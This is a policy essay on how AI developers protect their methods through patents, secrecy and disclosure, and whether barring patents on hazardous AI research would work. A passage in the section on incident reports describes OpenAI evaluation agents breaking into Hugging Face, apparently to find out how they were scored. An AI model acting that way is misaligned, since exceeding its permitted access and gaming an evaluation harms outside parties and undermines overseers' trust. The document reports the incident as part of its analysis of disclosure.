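The change came through a Google patent application on training one model on a series of tasks. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Google's method adjusts the model's parameters to learn the new task while protecting its performance on earlier ones. The patent office's appeal board rejected the claims as an abstract idea. A review panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, threw out that rejection in September 2025 in *Ex Parte Desjardins*. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025)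 reports that the panel found the rejection "troubling", given how important AI is to American interests.

Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, explained the panel's reasoning to patent examiners. The panel agreed that the claims contained a mathematical idea, but decided that the claims as a whole put it to practical use because the method improved how the model itself worked. The model kept its earlier skills and needed less storage, and the system became simpler. Kim's memo added the decision to the examiners' manual with immediate effect. He described it as consistent with existing practice, but Bloomberg Government, in *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026), judged that the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years.

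The decision doesn't guarantee anyone a patent. The panel left in place a separate rejection of Google's claims for obviousness, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted. The decision also doesn't bind the courts. In April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to scheduling television broadcasts and live events. A company with a real improvement in training now has a reasonable chance of getting a patent, but it can be less sure that the patent would survive a lawsuit.

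If doubts about eligibility were the main obstacle, applications should have increased after September 2025. Most applications filed since then will not become public until spring 2027 or later, so it is too early to tell.

### Which protection fits which asset

An AI developer has several kinds of valuable information, and patents suit only some of them:

| Asset | Usual protection | Why |
|---|---|---|
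| Model weights | Secrecy, computer security, contracts | Whoever copies them has the model |
| Training data | Secrecy | Patents don't cover a collection of data |
| Training methods | Secrecy, some patents | Rivals can use them unseen |
| Architecture | Secrecy or publication, some patents | Rivals often find workable alternatives |
| Chips | Patents and secrecy | Buyers can take the chip apart, but not the factory |
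| Dangerous-capability findings | Withholding details | A finding is usually not an invention |

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make a model work. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, so customers can use it for years without being able to take it apart. Copyright may not protect weights, because no person wrote them. A developer that publishes its weights can attach a licence, but it can't get the copies back.

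Developers have a second reason to hide training data, because listing their sources makes it easier to sue them. Authors and publishers have already sued several developers for copying books and articles. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Training methods are patentable in principle, but a patent on one is as hard to enforce as a patent on any other hidden process. Rivals train their models inside their own data centres, and different methods can produce very similar answers. An American court can order a company to hand over its internal records, but only after the patent's owner has filed a complaint with enough facts to make infringement plausible. To use invented figures, if a method would earn royalties of 50 from each of four rivals but the owner can prove infringement only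 one time in ten, the patent is worth 20 on average. The owner does better with secrecy if a few months' lead is worth more than that, and secrecy also avoids disclosing the method to all four rivals in a patent.

In 2017, Google published the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It also patented the design, but competitors still built their businesses on it. Few companies would now publish such an important design.

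An AI developer might find that its model has a dangerous capability, such as planning an attack on a power company's network. This finding is a fact about the model, so there is normally nothing to patent. The developer can publish the general conclusion, leave out the prompts that produced the result, and share them with government testers in confidence.

### Four months and eighteen months

Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, which is a long time in AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that the open models had been an average of four months behind since January. The difference in capability was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

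If a company files a patent application on a new training method on 1 January 2026 and releases a model that uses it the same day, an open model of equal ability appears, on average, around 1 May 2026. The application becomes public on 1 July 2027, 14 months later. Companies can pay for faster examination, and The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that OpenAI had received some patents within nine or ten months of filing. Even then, an open model has probably caught up before the company can exclude competitors.

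Other estimates of the lag differ, partly because they measure different abilities:

| Estimate | What it measures | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

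The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The third is from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*; the institute's earlier figure was six to ten months. All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Even if Epoch's four-month figure were doubled, the gap would be only eight months.

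These figures measure how long it takes someone else to release an equally capable model by any method, which is not a direct measure of how long a secret lasts. The original method may stay secret for years after it stops giving its owner an advantage. The developer may also have used the method privately for months before the release, and the figures leave that time out.

Secrecy accounts for only part of the lag, because the companies behind most open models also have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It also assumes that a follower who knew immediately how to copy an innovation would need about three months to train a model with it. That would leave one month of the four-month lag for working out what the leader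 had done. In practice, followers are often pursuing the same idea before the leader's model comes out. Secrecy about methods therefore seems to give a leading developer an advantage of months, and a 20-year patent would last far longer than the developer needs.

A few months can still matter for safety. The AI Security Institute describes the lag in cyber capability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that researchers had given GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

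### How the secrets get out

Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they talk to friends at other companies. California, where many leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade secret law helps little, since a former employer can hardly prove that a researcher skipped an experiment at a new company because he already knew it would fail. Epoch AI points out that people also move from universities and smaller companies to the richest developers, so staff moves don't only help those who are behind.

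Rivals can rediscover a method without a leak. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A company can hide how a model works, but selling it shows rivals what is possible and where to put their effort.

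A rival can also train a model on a leading model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

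Distillation resembles reverse engineering, which trade secret law allows, so developers rely on their terms of service and on blocking suspicious accounts. Distillation copies abilities imperfectly, especially into small models. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 answered 71.5 percent correctly, compared with 62.1 percent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Developers can limit distillation further by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

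Theft is the only one of these routes that clearly breaks trade secret law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A single security failure does the most damage when it exposes a model's weights, because the thief can run the model immediately and remove its safeguards, whereas someone who steals designs or training methods still needs chips, data and time to use them.

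### What companies publish now

AI developers have become more secretive since 2024, and no patent bar caused the change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
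|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

The fall overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues revised the questions in 2025 and made some harder. Two other changes are easier to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

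Google, OpenAI and four other companies scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that publish their models' weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open-weight models, scored 32 and 26. Anyone can download and run their models without learning what data went into them.

Companies have also become slower to publish research papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. That is a third of the usual wait before a patent application is published, but longer than the four months by which open models trail closed ones. Companies have been less consistent about releasing model weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company kept the weights of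 its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

Competition probably explains most of this secrecy. The companies had little commercial reason to hide their methods when few customers would pay for a language model. Safety gives them another reason in a few areas, and outsiders often can't tell which motive explains a particular omission.

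### Safety information without patents

Developers publish most of their safety information in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it for dangerous abilities. Developers can use them to warn each other and the public within days of a release. A system card also reveals much less than a patent would, because the company gives its conclusions without instructions that others could follow. As a result, outsiders often can't check those conclusions. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report evaluations of risk but say little about their methods, and that only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

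The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, complained that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

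Incident reports can contain more detail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. These reports let other developers learn from the failure about six weeks after it happened. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A company has more choice about whether to disclose an accident that stays inside its own network.

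Several governments no longer leave this choice entirely to the companies:

| Law | What developers must publish | What they must tell the government | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Developers may redact them |
| New York, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Developers may redact them |
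| European Union, since August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents for the most capable models | Officials must keep them confidential |

The American laws let the developer decide first what counts as a trade secret. California limits this by requiring the developer to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full version for five years. The European approach resembles the old duty to report nuclear inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission, because officials can see details that the public can't. None of these laws requires a developer to publish a method in enough detail for a competitor to repeat it, as a patent would.

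## What would a patent bar change for hazardous AI research?

A patent bar would have little effect on the leading AI developers, because they now patent few of their training methods. It would matter more to start-ups, universities and chip designers, and its effect would depend heavily on how legislators defined hazardous research.

### Has anyone proposed one?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to bar patents on dangerous AI as a class, as Congress did for atomic weapons. The closest American idea is to revive the moral utility doctrine, under which courts refused patents on inventions with mainly immoral uses, such as gambling machines. *Can Moral Utility Deter American Tech's Complicity in Human Rights Abuses* (2021), a post on a law journal's blog, discusses the doctrine in connection with technology that aids repression, but notes that many experts consider it very weak or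 dead. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a 1999 court decision established that immorality is no reason to refuse a patent, and morality now plays no meaningful role in American patent examination.

European patent law excludes inventions whose commercial use would offend morality or public order. Eskola (2020) tries to work out in *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* how officials could apply this test to AI inventions case by case, and Acosta (2024) defends moral limits on patents more generally in *On value-laden patents*. However, the European Patent Office (EPO) reads the exclusion narrowly. Under the EPO's *Exceptions to patentability*, examiners should object only if the public would probably find the invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable. The possibility of abuse is not enough if the invention also has acceptable uses.

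An AI practice that the European Union has banned can still be patentable. The legal scholars Engel and Faber examined the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act and found that nearly all have exceptions, so a company could still use a patented invention lawfully in some cases. They therefore reject a blanket exclusion of banned practices from patenting. The IPKat guest post *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI* (2025) makes the same argument in English. Sun (2023) instead offers principles to protect the public interest when AI inventions receive patents.

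### Which inventions would it cover?

The American atomic bar applies to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. A bar with similar wording would miss nearly all hazardous AI research, because few AI methods are useful only for causing harm. For example, a method that helps a model find software flaws also helps the software's makers fix them. Broader wording, such as "any method that could enable serious harm", might cover much of the field, and patent examiners would have to predict how people could misuse each invention. Examiners are already behind. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, testified that 788,229 applications were awaiting examination at the end of September 2025.

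For dual-use inventions, the atomic statute lets the patent stand but gives its owner no rights against use in weapons. Copying this rule for AI would backfire. The owner of a patented chip could stop a hospital from using copies, but not a company doing hazardous research, so the hazardous research would get cheaper chips. The nuclear rule benefited the government as a user, whereas the AI rule would benefit the companies that legislators wanted to discourage.

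Trade law is another obstacle because the TRIPS agreement generally requires members of the World Trade Organization to offer patents in every field of technology. A country may exclude an invention to protect public order or morality only if that protection requires preventing the invention's commercial use. The United States would therefore struggle to justify denying patents on an AI method while letting companies sell it, unless the agreement's national security exception applied.

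### Four inventors

Suppose Congress passed a fairly broad bar anyway. The model of the inventor's choice, with lead time added to it, suggests these responses:

| Inventor | Likely response | Effort | Public knowledge | What regulators can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with a secret training method | Keeps it secret, as before | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Start-up with an offensive cyber tool | Finds a government customer, rewords its application or closes | Somewhat lower | Slightly less | Less, if it files nothing |
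| University group that patents and publishes | Publishes without a patent | Almost unchanged | The same, perhaps sooner | The paper, when everyone else sees it |
| Chip designer | Relies on its head start or drops the project | Lower, if the bar covers the chip | Less about the design | The chip, once it is on sale |

These are predictions from the model, and all the figures in the four examples below are invented.

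The frontier developer spends 10 on a training method. A patent would bring in 20, but keeping the method secret and selling access to a better model brings in 60, so the patent bar removes an option the developer was not going to use. The bar might help the developer slightly, because no university or competitor could patent the same method and sue. The University of Tennessee's licensing arm, for example, has sued Anthropic over two older patents.

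The start-up's tool finds weaknesses in computer networks and writes attacks that exploit them. The start-up needs 10 from investors and has a 40 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, it will be worth 30 with patents but only 22 without, since rivals could then copy its product. The investors' expected return is therefore 12 with patents, so they invest, but 8.8 without, so they refuse. If a defence agency pays 2 in advance for early access, however, the investors need to put in only 8, and the project goes ahead even without patents.

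A bar is most likely to suppress hazardous work in this case, but only if investors in cyber companies care much about patents. In the American survey, only about a quarter of the smallest firms considered patents even somewhat important. A start-up might impress investors just as well with a demonstration or a signed contract. It could also try to avoid the bar by describing its invention as a way to test a network's defences, much as the bomb project's patent lawyers described a bomb switch as suitable for any airborne bomb.

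A university group usually has a grant to cover its costs, and its members need publications to advance their careers. If the grant covers the full cost, losing the expected licence fees doesn't stop the research. A patent bar may even lead the group to publish sooner, which is the opposite of what legislators would want for a hazardous method. American law gives inventors a year to file after they disclose an invention, but most other countries don't, so a careful university asks its researchers to hold a paper back until it has filed the application. If the method can't be patented, they have no reason to wait.

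The university would also lose the power to set licence conditions like those the Broad Institute set for gene editing. A spin-out that planned to turn the method into a product might not find investors, in which case the bar would suppress the product but not knowledge of the method.

The chip designer is the most exposed, because buyers can take a chip apart and development is expensive. Suppose a design costs 10 to develop and earns 6 a year for three years, until newer chips replace it. With a patent, it earns 18. Without one, if a rival can copy the chip in 18 months, the design earns 9, less than it cost, and the company drops it. If copying takes two years, perhaps because the rival must wait for space in a suitable factory, the design earns 12 and goes ahead.

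Developers usually train dangerous and harmless AI models on the same chips. A patent bar broad enough to suppress a new AI chip would also suppress its use in weather forecasting and medical research, while a narrow bar would leave the chip patentable.

### The case for a bar

A bar would keep the government from publishing instructions for dangerous methods. This matters most where patents are most informative, as they seem to be in chemistry. An application for an AI system that designs toxic compounds might describe its training data and the steps for ranking candidates in enough detail for a skilled reader to repeat them. A bar matters less for general training methods, which the leading developers mostly leave out of patents and which universities publish in papers. Officials could also use a secrecy order to block publication of the occasional dangerous application, without denying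 patents to everyone else in the field.

A bar would also remove a reward, which might end projects that were barely worth starting, like the cyber start-up's. How much that helps depends on whether someone else would soon produce the same capability. A general model trained to write better software may also become better at attacking it, so the start-up's withdrawal might delay the capability by only a few months. The delay could be longer for a specialized tool that no large developer is working on.

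Supporters could add that a bar expresses society's disapproval. Acosta argues that ethical reflection within patent systems is valuable, and a public statement that some research deserves no reward might influence universities and investors who worry about their reputations. But the message is likely to confuse other people. Many already think a patent is a permit, so they may mistake a bar on patents for a ban on the research. Legislators might also pass a bar because it costs nothing, and then feel they had dealt with the problem.

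The last argument for a bar is that no single company should own a dangerous method. If one firm patented the best way to simulate an attack on a power grid, grid operators would need its permission to use that method to test their own defences. Under a bar, they could use it without permission if they knew how it worked. But a company that keeps the method secret controls it more completely than a patent owner does, and for as long as the secret lasts.

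A patent bar would probably benefit the largest companies. Gross suggests that secrecy orders may help incumbents and firms that already rely on secrecy by restricting their rivals' inventions. A bar would similarly hurt a small company with one good idea more than a developer with its own data centres. Legislators worried about ownership could instead require a patent's owner to license it to defenders, much as the atomic statute required licensing of important civil inventions.

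### The case against a bar

Opponents of a patent bar can point out that the main AI developers earn their money by selling access to their models. A bar would therefore do these companies no harm, which supporters might offer as a reason to accept it. But it would also leave the most capable systems untouched while discouraging some smaller inventors.

A bar would also reduce the little that the companies still disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic file so few applications that readers would lose little from them, but Google files hundreds. When an application contains a hazardous method, the bar is meant to reduce disclosure. The loss would matter most if the bar defined hazardous methods so broadly that defensive and safety methods also went unpublished.

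The government would lose information too. Locke describes the Patent Office as a funnel that lets officials see hundreds of thousands of inventions a year before the public does. Inventors would have no reason to apply for a patent in a barred class, so officials would see fewer of the inventions they most wanted to see. This loss would matter less for frontier AI, whose important training methods never reach the Patent Office, than for chips and smaller companies' specialized tools.

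Finally, inventors could seek patents abroad. The European test would exclude few hazardous AI methods, and anyone in the United States can read a published European application. A US bar would then not prevent publication, and the inventor would still get a patent in a large market.

American law gives officials some control over patent filings abroad. PRIA's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* (2026) explains that filing an American application counts as a request for a licence to file abroad, and that inventors who haven't filed at home may need to petition for one. Under a bar, more of them would have to petition, and officials could use the petitions to spot dangerous inventions. An inventor who skips this step ordinarily loses the right to an American patent, which would be no penalty under a bar. Deliberate violations are also a crime. But the licence rule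 covers only inventions made in the United States, so a developer in Beijing or Paris could still patent in its own country and publish whatever it liked.

### What AI lacks that nuclear weapons had

The bar on atomic weapon patents cost inventors little because the rest of the 1946 Act already made the government their only lawful buyer. AI developers, however, sell to businesses, governments and ordinary people. Even if a government refuses to reward a hazardous method, private customers will still pay for it as part of a better model.

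Bomb-makers also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which the government owned. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares them with fissile material. But private companies own most of the chips, and a chip that has trained one model can train another. Unlike plutonium, a trained model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it did.

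American weapons work also took place at government sites or under government contracts, with guards, security clearances and staff who had agreed to keep secrets. Hazardous AI research takes place in company data centres, universities and sometimes people's homes. Most of the researchers have no secrecy agreement with the government, though they may have one with their employers.

Newman and Miller described the 1946 Act as an attempt to control each activity no more drastically than necessary. Patent provisions were a small part of that system and did the least to restrain the bomb. A patent bar on AI without the other controls would copy only that part.

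### Reporting to the government

Other measures act on the research or on what people may say about it. They differ most in whether they would reach the frontier developer's secret training method:

| Measure | Would it reach a secret training method? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patent bar | No | The developer doesn't need a patent |
| Reporting duty | Yes, if the developer complies | Deciding what to report |
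| Secrecy order | No, because nobody files an application | Reaches only inventions in the patent system |
| Classification | Yes | Freedom of speech |
| Licensing | Yes, by controlling when the developer may use it | Needs a new law and a fast agency |
| Limit on computing power | Partly, by restricting large training runs | Better methods need less power |

A confidential reporting duty, like the one Congress imposed on nuclear inventors, would require inventors to disclose the method to the government but not to anyone else. Nuclear inventors get 180 days to report, which would be too long for AI. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in about four months on average, so a report could arrive two months after anyone could download an equally capable model.

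The trigger for reporting would also have to be different. Engineers know when they are improving a uranium centrifuge, but AI researchers may not know that a method is hazardous until someone tests the finished model. Legislators could require a report when a test shows that a model exceeds a specified level of danger, or when a company starts a training run above a certain size. The new American and European laws already require some such reports, but they focus on serious incidents rather than new methods.

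The reports would be dangerous if they contained working details, because a spy could steal many companies' methods from one office. Officials could reduce this risk by asking companies to report only what a method does and inspecting the details on site. They would still depend on honest reporting. Officials could easily watch a few large developers, but they would be no better at finding an unknown programmer than the Atomic Energy Commission was at finding the lone inventor.

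A reporting duty doesn't require a patent bar. Under the atomic statute, a patent application can serve as the report. If AI inventors could still get patents, some would report voluntarily by filing applications.

### Secrecy orders

Secrecy orders can already cover AI inventions, provided the inventor applies for a patent. Under USPTO rules, an application under security review stays unpublished until at least six months after filing or three months after the office refers it to a defence agency, whichever is later.

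Such orders remain rare, although their number has grown. The figures below cover American fiscal years, which end on 30 September:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 0 | 6,471 |
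| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 18 | 6,543 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data. For 2025, the total in effect and the number on private inventors come from a patent attorney's video, *Your patent sucks*. The other two 2025 figures come from an unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024). This is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with the totals, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

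The Patent Office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, according to Squires, so it issued roughly one secrecy order for every 4,700 applications. About one in 26,000 applications led to an order on a private inventor. The number of orders in effect is a poor measure of current activity because some orders are decades old.

The jump to 356 new secrecy orders in 2024 is weak evidence of a response to AI, because the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them, none affected a private inventor, and the figures don't give the inventions' subjects. No AI invention is publicly known to be under a secrecy order, but this proves little because the inventor would be forbidden to reveal it. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria, so the public cannot know how broadly the orders apply.

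Secrecy orders on patent applications could easily cover AI, judging by how broad the government's 1971 list of subjects for review was. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that this list, the most recent readable one, included chemical warfare agents but also solar cells and inflatable boats. Nestor adds that the government now counts AI among its examples of threats to national security.

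Secrecy orders would miss most of the four inventors' hazardous work. The frontier developer files no patent applications, and the university group may publish before it files. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law made the second problem worse by letting inventors disclose more before filing, particularly abroad, without losing their rights. By the time an agency asks for secrecy, other researchers may have read the paper and run the code.

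A secrecy order could prevent the cyber start-up from showing investors or customers what it had made. Inventors have a right to compensation, but in 1980 a congressional committee called that right "more illusory than real". A start-up with good lawyers might therefore avoid the patent system. Secrecy orders work best on inventors who have a government customer or don't expect an order.

### Classifying AI research

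The government could instead make certain AI findings secret by law, as it did with Restricted Data. Such a law would apply to all four inventors, including the university group, but it would conflict with the First Amendment.

Mark and Scher think American courts would probably protect the algorithms for training and running a model as speech, but not its weights. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. The government treated encryption software as a weapon that needed an export licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein that his program was speech, and the appeals court distinguished the source code that people read from the object code that only machines use. Training algorithms resemble Bernstein's source code because engineers write and discuss them, while weights look more like object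 code because nobody discusses a trillion of them one by one. The US Supreme Court has never settled the question.

A rule that forbade researchers to publish would be a classic prior restraint, because it would stop speech before anyone heard it. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In 1971, the US government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but failed to meet the Supreme Court's standard. According to Mark and Scher, the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

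The *Progressive* magazine case is the only one in which a court directly considered information that is secret from birth. The district judge temporarily blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb because a nuclear war could end everyone's right to speak. He could point to the destruction such bombs had already caused in tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives the government a real incident to cite, but a judge would hardly call that irreparable damage to the nation.

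Classifying research doesn't by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The government has to enforce the rule, and a prosecution may require it to reveal more secrets in court. Partly for that reason, agencies often prefer to discipline leakers internally. They can do this to their own employees and contractors, but not to an independent AI researcher.

A patent bar avoids these problems because it doesn't forbid anyone to speak. But Nestor argues that a secrecy order against a private inventor could also be an unconstitutional prior restraint, though inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear the argument. The measures that would do most to keep hazardous knowledge from spreading are therefore also the most likely to fail in court.

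### Licences and limits on computing power

Mark and Scher describe a licensing system in which a company would need government approval to train a powerful model, release its weights or sell access to it. Their examples are aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor permits. The company would have to show that the model was safe, whether it had patented its methods, published them or kept them secret. A patent bar cannot stop a developer from using a secret training method, but a developer that was denied a license would have little use for one.

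Licensing also raises free-speech questions, but Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of it. The agency would need clear standards and quick decisions, applicants would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. If judges decided the rules regulated what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses, the government would only have to show an important interest. If they decided the rules restricted particular content, it would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In a 2010 case about training for terrorist groups, the US Supreme Court accepted a restriction without proof that an attack was imminent, which could help a regulator who feared AI-assisted biological weapons.

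Congress would probably have to pass a new law, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old one. If the agency takes a year to write a rule, developers may have changed their methods twice by the time it finishes. A licence required only in the United States would also leave foreign developers free to train and release their models.

Limits on computing power are easier to define, because officials can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. They would mostly affect the frontier developer and would not restrict the university group's small experiments. However, a fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. To use invented figures, suppose the law caps unlicensed training runs at 100 units of computing, a dangerous model needs 800 today, and better methods halve that amount every year. In three years the model would need only 100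 units, so anyone could train it without a licence.

Better training methods would thus determine how long the limit worked. A government relying on such a limit would have a strong reason to learn about these methods early, but a patent bar would leave fewer inventors with a reason to disclose them to it.
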